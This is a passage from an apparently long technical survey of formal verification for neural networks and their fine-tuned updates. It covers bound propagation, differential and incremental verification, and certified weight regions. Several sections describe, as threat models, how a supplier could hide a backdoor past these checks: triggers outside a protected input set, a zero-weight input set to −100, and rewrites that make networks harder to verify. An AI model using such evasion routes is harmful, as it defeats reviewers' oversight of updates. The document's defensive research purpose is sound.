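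For a ReLU network, much of the difficulty comes from ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative within the computed bounds, and the number of these ReLUs depends on the input set. If x1 in the toy network ranges only from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.4, then x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, so the input to the ReLU in h2 has a fixed sign and the linear bound proves the property without splitting.

The same effect makes some proofs about VGG16 easy despite its 138 million parameters. The benchmark's input sets allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values of an image. A change to one pixel affects only a few units in the first layers, and the inputs to most later ReLUs may keep their signs. α,β-CROWN finished several instances in about nine seconds.

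The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, which is manageable, but halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. With only two inputs, tools could verify lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

When inputs have few dimensions, a proof can even cover every input that the network is designed to receive, including any that could act as a trigger. In the cersyve benchmark, tools must check safety properties over the entire bounded state space of control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

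Proofs for image models are far more local, covering only small changes to a given image. In the vision transformer benchmark, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Such a set contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ digital images, too many to test, but this is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. A trigger such as a small white square changes a few pixels by much more than one step, so an image containing it normally lies outside the set.

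Verifiers often couldn't complete even these local proofs for the transformers. The designers had made the networks narrow and only two or three layers deep, and had replaced a normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of images correctly. The 77 unsolved instances don't represent the failure rate on all images, because the designers had also removed those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. Still, the result shows that a network with 70,000 parameters can be harder to verify than one with 138 million.

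How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights express the function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. In a benchmark that mixes original networks with ones rewritten by ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, but NNV solved only 57. A supplier could use such a rewrite to make an update harder to check without changing its behaviour.

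Training can make a network easier to verify, though this usually reduces its accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one of these networks classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved its answer correct and stable for 66% of them when pixels could change by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A reviewer can't assume that the supplier of an ordinary fine-tuned model trained it this way.

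### Better bounds for attention

Transformers pose an additional problem because self-attention stays nonlinear even after the verifier fixes the signs of the ReLUs. An attention head computes query, key and value vectors for each token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A verifier therefore has to bound both a product of two varying quantities and the softmax.

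Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on the product. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used q as the limit, so when q = 1 and k = 0.2 it gave 1 instead of 0.2. The smaller of q and k would be a better limit, but it isn't a linear function. Liu and colleagues write it as q − ReLU(q − k) and apply the known relaxations of ReLU. This gives the linear limits (1 − α)q + αk, with α between 0 and 1, and an optimiser chooses a separate α for each product.

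They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. In each task, they certified how far the embedding of one word, the vector that represents it inside the model, could move without changing the classification. On six-layer models, the optimised method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those from the earlier method, but the average time for one of the two datasets rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

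If the verifier knows only a separate range for each score, it can bound the softmax-weighted average of the token values exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that this average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. The verifier sorts the tokens by value, sets the scores of the lowest-valued tokens to their maximum and the rest to their minimum, and finds the cutoff that gives the lowest average. For 16 tokens, it checks 17 cutoffs instead of 65,536 combinations of endpoints.

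On a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only a separate range for each score. A better method would therefore need information about how the scores vary together or how they relate to the values.

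In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traces the difficulty of verifying transformers to the product of queries and keys, whereas others attribute it to the softmax. An algorithm can find the exact worst case for a head in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query varies as well. Ataei's method represents the products jointly instead of bounding each one separately. Its error scales with the square of the size of the input set, so halving that size cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

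Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small's 12 layers. With the query fixed, the new bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each certificate covers only one head and assumes a limit on the changes that reach it. A certificate for the whole model would also have to bound how those changes grow through the other layers.

### What to prove about a language model

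Even a perfect verifier would need a suitable set of inputs. Most of these methods use a ball or box around an embedding, but text consists of separate tokens, so most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words, which limits the practical value of the proof. A paraphrase of the original sentence can also lie far outside the ball.

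The safeNLP benchmark addresses part of this problem. It is built from questions, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants with the same meaning, which a separate language model converts into vectors. For the smallest box around each group of variants, a verifier must determine whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the vectors.

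A list of permitted tokens would describe the inputs exactly. Ataei shows how to efficiently find the exact worst case over listed token substitutions for a single attention head, but the method does not extend to a whole model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A proof that rules out a backdoor with an unknown trigger would have to cover all of these prompts, and longer ones too.

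The condition on the output is just as difficult. For a classifier, it can be as simple as "the correct class has the highest score". But a language model scores one token at a time, and each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so a claim about a 100-token answer involves 100 linked runs of the network. There is also no agreed formula for "the answer is harmless".

A second network could act as the judge. One VNN-COMP benchmark does something similar for images. A generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances. For a language model, this approach could at best prove that the judge classifies every answer in the set as safe, including any harmful answers it misclassifies.

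## Proving that the old and new networks agree

Differential verification analyses the base and updated networks together and bounds how far apart their outputs can be on any input in a set. Verifying the updated network from scratch doesn't use the base model, even though the two networks usually have similar weights.

With such a bound, a safety proof for the base model can also cover the updated one. Suppose the base model's output stays at least m above the lowest permitted value for every input in a set X. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than m on X, the updated model's output never falls below that value there either. For a classifier, the margin between the top two scores must exceed twice the largest change in any score, since one score can fall while another rises. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu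 and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to transfer certificates between a network and its pruned copy, from which some weights or neurons have been removed.

The reviewer verifies the base model once, then needs one proof of agreement for each update. Agreement is also useful when nobody can verify the base model, because the base model can serve as the specification. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) notes that agreement with another network is comparatively easy to formalise. The resulting certificate is only relative, since a model that agrees with an unsafe base model is unsafe too.

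### Why joint analysis helps

In the toy network, interval bounds put the base output between −1 and 2 and the updated output between −1 and 2.1. Subtracting one range from the other puts the difference between −1 − 2 = −3 and 2.1 − (−1) = 3.1. This is far too wide, because the subtraction ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Tracking the difference layer by layer gives:

- The input to the ReLU in h1 rises by 0.1x1, which is between 0 and 0.1. This input is never negative in either network, so h1 rises by the same amount.
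- h2 has the same weights and inputs in both networks, so its difference is 0.
- y therefore rises by between 0 and 0.1.

The base output is never negative on the square, and the update never lowers it, so the updated network meets the specification. The base model's margin is zero here, so the proof relies on the direction of the change as well as its size. If the supplier lowers the weight to 0.9 instead, the difference lies between −0.1 and 0, and the proof correctly fails.

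Analyzing two networks separately can fail to show that they agree, even when they are identical. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built a combined network that computes f(x) − f(x) and used existing verifiers to try to prove that its output is close to zero. DeepPoly could not prove this however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

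### How the algorithm works

The algorithm pairs each neuron in the base model with the neuron in the same position in the updated model, so both networks need the same layout. Zeros can fill the positions of pruned neurons, and merging a LoRA adapter leaves the layout unchanged.

**The affine step.** Let z be the vector that enters a layer of the base model and z + d the vector that enters the same layer of the updated model. At the network's input, d is zero. If the layer's weights change from W to W + Δ and its biases from b to b′, the difference between the two results is:

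(W + Δ)(z + d) + b′ − (Wz + b) = (W + Δ)d + Δz + (b′ − b)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of this layer's update. For a LoRA adapter, Δz is BAz. Since Δz depends on z, the algorithm also needs ordinary bounds on the values inside each network.

If both paired neurons always receive positive inputs, ReLU leaves the difference between them unchanged. If both always receive negative inputs, the difference becomes zero. In every other case, the output difference lies between zero and the input difference. Teuber and colleagues distinguish nine cases, because each neuron's input can be always positive, always negative or not known to be either. Six need no further approximation, and the other three add an error term.

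If the final bound is too wide, ReluDiff refines the analysis. It first tests some sampled inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the input region in two and analyses each part. It chooses where to split by comparing the two networks' gradients, which indicate which inputs most affect the difference between their outputs. A proof does not depend on the sampled inputs.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

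ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. Its main weakness was that, for undecided neurons, it replaced a formula in terms of the inputs with a fixed range. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced these ranges with sloping bounds that keep some of the dependence on the inputs. It also gave some hidden differences their own symbols, so that errors could partly cancel in later layers.

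They illustrated the gains on a small network whose weights they rounded to whole numbers, with both inputs between −2 and 2:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff on a benchmark of 49 networks. The same year, *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time.

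VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of "noise terms" that range from −1 to 1. In the toy network, x1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e1, where e1 is a noise term. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. All three share noise terms for the inputs, so the analysis accounts for both networks receiving the same x1. VeryDiff is sound, but it is not guaranteed to be complete because it splits only the input region and never individual ReLUs.

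### Three definitions of agreement

"The networks agree" can mean at least three things. For a base model f, an updated model f′ and an input set X:

- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** both networks give the highest score to the same class for every x in X.
- **Confidence-based equivalence:** both networks choose the same class for every x in X on which the base model's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is the probability that the softmax function assigns to the chosen class.

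Either of the first two conditions can hold without the other. If two scores change from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, each moves by only 0.01, but the predicted class changes. If they change from 1 and 0 to 100 and 0, the predicted class stays the same even though one score moves by 99.

Teuber and colleagues introduced the third definition and compared VeryDiff with the general verifier α,β-CROWN. The updated networks were pruned copies of the originals, and some were trained further after pruning. One set of networks classifies particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

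| Requirement | Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 | 15.4 times |
| ε-equivalence | Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 516.9 times |
| Confidence-based | Particle jets | 77 | 18 | 324.5 times |

For the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff certified 327% more queries. The speedups cover only queries that both tools solved, so the 324.5-fold speedup is based on at most 18 queries. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the speedup for the digit networks may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on them tightening bounds for individual neurons. α,β-CROWN was better at finding disagreements. It found 110 counterexamples on the digit networks, while VeryDiff found 62.

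Some of the confidence-based guarantees are also very weak. α,β-CROWN obtained guarantees for ten of the particle-jet networks. On three of these, VeryDiff did no better, and both tools proved agreement only where the base model was at least 99.99999% confident.

For Top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference brought no gain and slowed VeryDiff down. When the base model's confidence is at least δ, the score of its chosen class leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. An update that cannot shrink any lead by that much cannot change the class. But Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs on which the two leading scores are almost tied, where even a tiny reduction in the lead could change the class. For these inputs, a bound on the difference cannot prove that the class stays the same unless it rules out any reduction at all, so the verifier must rely on its bounds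 for the updated network alone. Teuber and colleagues argue that this problem limits every form of differential verification, not just those that use zonotopes.

### Quantised copies and larger networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. It suits differential verification because it is meant to leave the network's function almost unchanged. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the difference between a network and a copy that rounds both its weights and the values passed between layers. It first tracks the difference layer by layer. If the resulting bound is too loose, it encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and an exact solver determines whether the difference is small enough. This makes the method sound and complete.

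The tests used networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantised to between 4 and 10 bits. In a small worked example, rounding only the weights gives a largest error of 0.044, and rounding the intermediate values too raises it to 0.067. Comparing only the stored weights would miss the error from rounding the intermediate values.

For compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) offers a weaker, probabilistic certificate of similar behaviour. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives error formulas for each component of a quantised transformer. These formulas avoid a verifier's search but still need valid limits on the values inside the model.

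Recent progress on tracking differences has mostly concerned two inputs to one network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts VeryDiff to prove that similar inputs receive the same classification, provided the network is confident about both. Earlier tools for this task could handle about 15 ReLUs, while the new one handles networks with layers of up to 500 ReLUs, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The researchers also checked their core soundness results in the proof assistant Isabelle, which guards against mathematical mistakes but not every programming error.

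Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, improve the splitting step with a tool called SABRE. It splits on whether the difference between paired neurons is positive or negative, instead of on the sign of one neuron's input. SABRE solved more of the 817 test problems than methods that split on individual neurons. It remains incomplete, and the tests again compared two runs of one network. The same kind of split might also help compare a base model with an update.

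Pretrained transformers are still too large for such proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that methods that propagate sets of inputs have not reached that scale even for output properties of a single model. Existing equivalence checks for large models address a different problem. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), for example, compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks. It can catch a faulty translation between frameworks, but it does not bound the effect of changed weights.

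### Fine-tuning is meant to change the function

Pruning and quantisation are meant to preserve the base model's function, so a reviewer can reasonably demand agreement on every input. Fine-tuning is meant to change that function: if a supplier fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions better, full agreement on those questions would mean the training had failed. The reviewer can then require agreement only on a protected set of inputs where behaviour should stay the same, which someone has to define.

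A reviewer who chooses the protected set badly can miss a violation. In the toy network, suppose the reviewer protects only inputs with x2 ≥ 0.1. The base output is at least 0.1 on this set, and lowering the weight on x1 in h1 to 0.9 reduces the output by at most 0.1, so the margin argument proves that y ≥ 0 there. But the update violates the original specification at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which lies outside the set. A malicious supplier who knows the protected set can place a backdoor outside it.

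For a language model, protecting every input that the supplier's brief does not mention would require an exact rule that separates medical prompts from all others, even when a prompt mixes topics. Confidence-based equivalence needs no such rule, because it protects every input in X on which the base model is confident. This includes triggered inputs that meet both conditions. But the criterion would also reject useful updates that correct a confident mistake.

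Another option is to estimate agreement from data. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proposes a way to fine-tune a model while preserving selected preferences of the original, with a statistical certificate based on held-out examples. How well the guarantee applies to old inputs depends on how well the data represent them. If no group of old inputs is more than C times as common in actual use as in the distribution the data came from, the failure rate in use is at most C times the rate in that distribution. If a trigger occurs in use but never in that distribution, no finite C exists, so this bound gives no guarantee.

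### Reusing the old proof

A reviewer can also reuse work done on the base model without requiring the two networks to agree. This suits fine-tuning better, because the updated model is allowed to behave differently as long as it still meets the specification.

A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. In the toy network, the verifier first fails to prove the property on the whole square, then proves it separately for x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2. After an update, the verifier can skip the failed attempt and start with these two cases, which are enough to decide whether the property holds for both the 1.1 and the 0.9 update.

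*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a tool called IVAN, which also removes splits that helped little in the original proof and favours those that worked well. In one small example, verifying the updated network takes nine bound computations from scratch, five when reusing the old tree, and three with IVAN. IVAN recomputes every bound on the new weights, so an unsuitable split can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

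IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu networks. Ugare and colleagues prove that for small enough weight changes, the old and new trees are identical. The old tree is less useful after larger changes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses proofs from a different kind of solver, also notes that the benefit depends on the size of the change.

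*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that uses the old tree to examine the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first. On 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or quantised networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the property failed and about as fast when it held. It would therefore mainly help a reviewer reject bad updates sooner.

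Ugare and colleagues list fine-tuning among the updates their method could handle, but a speedup of two to four times is too small to make verifying a large language model practical. The method also requires a completed proof for the base model, and the reviewer must run the verifier again for every update.

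## Certifying a region of permitted updates in advance

A reviewer can avoid running a verifier on every update by certifying a whole region of weight settings in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute locally invariant domains for this purpose.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model computes the score w1x1 + w2x2 with weights (2, −1), and the score must be positive for the input (1, 1). The base model's score is 1. If an update may change each weight by up to r in either direction, the lowest possible score is (2 − r) + (−1 − r) = 1 − 2r, which is positive whenever r is below 0.5. A reviewer could choose r = 0.45 and publish permitted ranges of 1.55 to 2.45 for the first weight and −1.45 to −0.55 for the second.

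The update (−0.4, +0.3) gives weights of 1.6 and −0.7. Both are inside the box, so the reviewer can approve the update without calculating the new score, which is 0.9. The check never approves a harmful update, but it can reject a harmless one. For example, the update (+1, 0) raises the score to 2 but fails the check because it moves the first weight to 3, outside the box.

The limits don't have to be symmetric. Raising either weight can only raise the score on this input, so the reviewer could drop the upper limits and accept (+1, 0) as well. In the toy network from earlier sections, raising the weight on x1 in h1 is safe but any decrease violates the specification, so a symmetric box would not allow that weight to change.

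### The definition

Let φ measure how badly a model does on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let P be the distribution of examples in the original task, and δ the highest acceptable average of φ. A connected region T that contains the base weights is a locally invariant domain if:

average of φ(θ′, x, y) over P ≤ δ, for every weight setting θ′ in T

The guarantee holds even if the supplier trained on data chosen to do harm. It does not cover how well the updated model performs its new task.

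If the base model meets the requirement, its weights alone form a valid region, but that region permits no updates. The aim is therefore to find the largest valid region. This is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes.

### Building the box

The method relies on interval bounds, but it applies them to the weights. The verifiers described earlier push a range of inputs through fixed weights, whereas here each input is a known example and the weights vary. After the first layer, both the weights and the values they multiply are ranges. A weight between 1.9 and 2.1 times a value between 0.9 and 1.1, for instance, gives a product between 1.71 and 2.31. (The fast matrix formula in the paper gives 1.69 to 2.31, which is slightly wider but still sound.)

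For a classifier, the method takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is a lower bound on every model's accuracy on those examples. Computing this bound takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

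To find a large box, the search tries to maximise:

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on the average error)

Here λ is a nonnegative penalty. The search uses a primal-dual method, which alternates between adjusting the limits to increase this total and adjusting λ. When the error bound exceeds δ, λ rises until shrinking the box increases the total, and when the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. The paper prints both update formulas with the opposite signs, apparently by mistake. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search replaces it with a smooth substitute, the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

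The search can end on a box that breaks the requirement, so the last step is to recompute the bound for the finished box, using true accuracy. Only this final certificate has to be sound, because a bug in the search might produce a box too small to be useful but can't cause an invalid box to be certified.

The search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the ones that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. Later steps seemed mainly to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one.

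### Checking an update

Building the box takes data and computing time, but checking an update only requires comparing each weight with its limits. For a LoRA adapter, the reviewer first computes BA and adds it to the base weights. Rounding causes less trouble than in an exact rank check, because the reviewer can compare the merged weights as stored.

If an update falls outside the box, the supplier can project it by moving each weight to the nearest permitted value. In the two-weight example, (+1, 0) becomes (+0.45, 0). The projected model is certified, though it may have lost some of what it learned. The supplier can reduce this loss by projecting after every training step, so that training adapts to the limits. To protect several tasks, the supplier can keep the update within the intersection of their boxes, which can shrink but not grow as tasks are added.

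In a timing test on two small image tasks, the whole process took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

The developer of an open model could publish such limits for everyone who fine-tunes it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that language models can pass standard black-box alignment tests and then become severely misaligned after one benign update, so testing the base model can't replace these limits.

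### The earlier method, InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used weight boxes to stop a network forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. Its algorithm, InterContiNet, first trains the centre of each weight's interval, then shrinks the intervals until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. If a network is 95.3% accurate on its first task and the chosen fraction is 95%, its accuracy on that task should never fall below about 90.5%.

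They tested it in three ways on images from ten classes, which the network learned two at a time. In the "task" version, the network is given the pair each image comes from. In the "domain" version it isn't, but it only has to make a two-way choice, such as odd or even. In the "class" version it must choose among all ten classes.

| Images | Version | Guaranteed fraction of original accuracy | Actual average accuracy at the end |
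|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Task | 90% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Domain | 80% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Class | 80% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Task | 10% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Domain | 10% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class | 10% | 19.1% |

The CIFAR-10 guarantees are worthless for two-way choices, where guessing is right half the time. In the class version on digits, the box protected old skills by leaving too little room to learn new ones. If the network kept at least 80% of its accuracy on every task and still averaged only 40.7%, it can't have averaged more than about 51% when it first learned the tasks.

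Wołczyk and colleagues note that the guarantees apply to the training set, so accuracy on new images could be lower. InterContiNet also uses a running average over recent batches of data, which is only an estimate, to determine when to stop shrinking the box.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a box separately from training, so they can start from a model someone else has trained. The box's limits can be asymmetric, and they search for a large box instead of shrinking a wide one until it passes. They found that InterContiNet's intervals were prone to collapse, and they note that its learning rates for the widths range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. In their timing test, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to compute its box.

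### The data that certify the box

So far, the bound covers only the examples used to compute it. Extending it to the whole distribution requires the safety margin from the first section. At 99% confidence, that margin is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 independent examples and 4.8 points for 1,000.

One sample is enough for every update in the box, even one the supplier designed after seeing the sample. For a fixed box, each example has a single worst-case error. The average of these errors over the distribution is at least as high as the average error of any model in the box, so the margin needs to cover only the uncertainty in that average.

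But this works only if the box was fixed without using the sample. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) imposes the same condition on a similar bound, requiring the class of predictors to be fixed independently of the evaluation data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that they hold the evaluation data out of training, but their published algorithm trains the first model and computes its box on the same dataset, and they describe no separate sample for the final certificate.

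The search widens the limits until those examples only just meet the requirement, so the certified accuracy on them is likely to overstate accuracy on new data. Holding the examples out of training wouldn't fix this if the search still used them. As written, the algorithm certifies accuracy on the examples it uses but doesn't justify the 99% confidence for new data.

The remedy is to use one set of examples to train the model, another to search for the box and a third to certify it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) similarly uses separate data for generating candidate prompts, for certifying and selecting them, and for the final test. If a reviewer certifies ten saved boxes on the same 10,000 examples and wants 99% confidence in all of them at once, the margin rises to about 1.9 points.

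### Which weights the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present certified and actual accuracy mainly in graphs. Their largest test of a complete network is Split-MNIST, the digit task described above. The network has two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, and the box covers all of its weights. In the task version, the network kept its old skills under every method they compared. In the domain and class versions, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew, but their method stayed competitive with methods that offer no guarantee.

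The box could be very restrictive. In the class version, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search used some data from the second task and selected which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. The certificate for the first task is still valid in that case, but the developer needs to know roughly what future updates will be for.

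For Split-CIFAR, they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the first task and then froze everything except its final classifier. They describe this part as a linear layer in the main text but as a multilayer network in the appendix. Either way, the box gives no guarantee about changes to the rest of ResNet-18.

In the language-model experiments, the researchers computed a box for only a single linear layer. They used frozen embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Alibaba and Voyage, to turn each text into a vector, and trained the layer on these vectors to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. After computing the box, they fine-tuned the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. The certificates gave non-trivial lower bounds on Jigsaw balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Accuracy on the new datasets sometimes fell slightly.

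They did the same for sentiment analysis, starting with English reviews and updating the layer on other languages. The bounds were again non-trivial, and accuracy on the new languages was often close to that of a standard method without guarantees. They did not certify changes to a language model's own weights, the kind a LoRA adapter makes, in either experiment.

A linear layer is also the easiest case, because each weight affects only one class's score, so interval bounds give the exact worst case for each example. The average over examples can still be too pessimistic, because the method uses the worst weights for each example separately. Suppose a model's output, wx + 0.5, must be positive, and w can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The worst w is −1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. The method counts both examples as failures, although no single w fails on both.

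### Why depth makes the box smaller

Interval bounds become much looser in deeper networks. Suppose every unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, and each incoming value is uncertain by ±0.01. Interval arithmetic adds up the worst cases and gives ±0.1, which is ten times as large, so after five such layers the interval could be 100,000 times as wide as at the start. If the errors were independent, most would cancel and the typical error would stay at about 0.01.

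A change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, so the search has to keep the permitted range for that weight very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen, leaving only the last layers free to change. Methods that compute tighter bounds, such as CROWN, could help, but they require more computation.

### Average accuracy and rare triggers

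A certified box can contain models with backdoors. Suppose the two-weight example also has a third input, with a weight of 0, and this input is 0 in all ordinary data. Its weight never affects the score on those data, so the box can allow that weight to take any value. An attacker can set it to −100 and pass the check. When a trigger changes the third input to 1, the score drops from 1 to −99.

Searching for the largest possible box may make this worse, since the search tends to give the most freedom to weights that barely matter on the available data, where a backdoor is easy to hide.

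Averages can hide ordinary mistakes too. Han, Jung and Lee point out in *SURE* that an update can improve a language model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed.

The specification can rule out the attack in the example by covering a range of inputs as well as a range of weights. If the third input can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of the three weights can change by up to r, the lowest score at x1 = x2 = 1 is 1 − 3r. The limit on r falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, which excludes the attacker's update. For a large model, though, the bounds over weights are still loose, and it is also difficult to choose and cover a set of inputs.

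When there are few enough situations to list, a certificate can cover each one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for agents that move around small grids. It lists every state in which some action is unsafe, then computes a box of weights for which the agent's most probable action is safe in all of them. If a state has M safe actions, the most probable action is safe whenever their combined probability exceeds M/(M + 1), because at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that.

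In one test, researchers took an agent that had learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and trained it on a new layout. After unrestricted training, its preferred action was still safe in 88% of the dangerous states on the old layout, but only 10% of its journeys there were safe. When training was confined to the box, the agent remained safe in every dangerous state and on every journey on the old layout, and it learned the new one just as well.

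Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli also test a certified region on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*. The method assumes a finite list of states, known unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its preferred action. A language model has far too many possible prompts for a reviewer to list.

### Pre-planned updates to medical devices

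Medical regulators already approve some updates in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). It authorises the planned changes as part of the original marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025.

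According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest their method for this purpose. The FDA asks for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and a plan for future updates can include testing each one before release. The paper makes this requirement sound closer to a proof by saying that the FDA allows pre-planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe.

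A certified box could still serve as one of the plan's acceptance criteria. For a device that reads scans, the box could guarantee a minimum average accuracy on patients like those in the certifying data. The manufacturer would still have to test whether an update improves the device and works for other groups of patients.

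## Proofs and estimates based on an explanation of the weights

A verifier applies the same bounding steps to every network, regardless of how the network works, but knowing how it works can make a proof much shorter. For example, the base version of the toy network computes x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2. Neither term is negative on the input square, so y ≥ 0. The update to 1.1 only adds 0.1x1, so the same proof covers it.

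Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for explanations like this by studying a trained network's weights and internal values. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns such explanations into proofs.

### What a compact proof consists of

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact answer, but most real input sets are far too large. A compact proof gives a lower bound on the accuracy with less computation. It has two parts:

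- a program that takes the weights and returns a number
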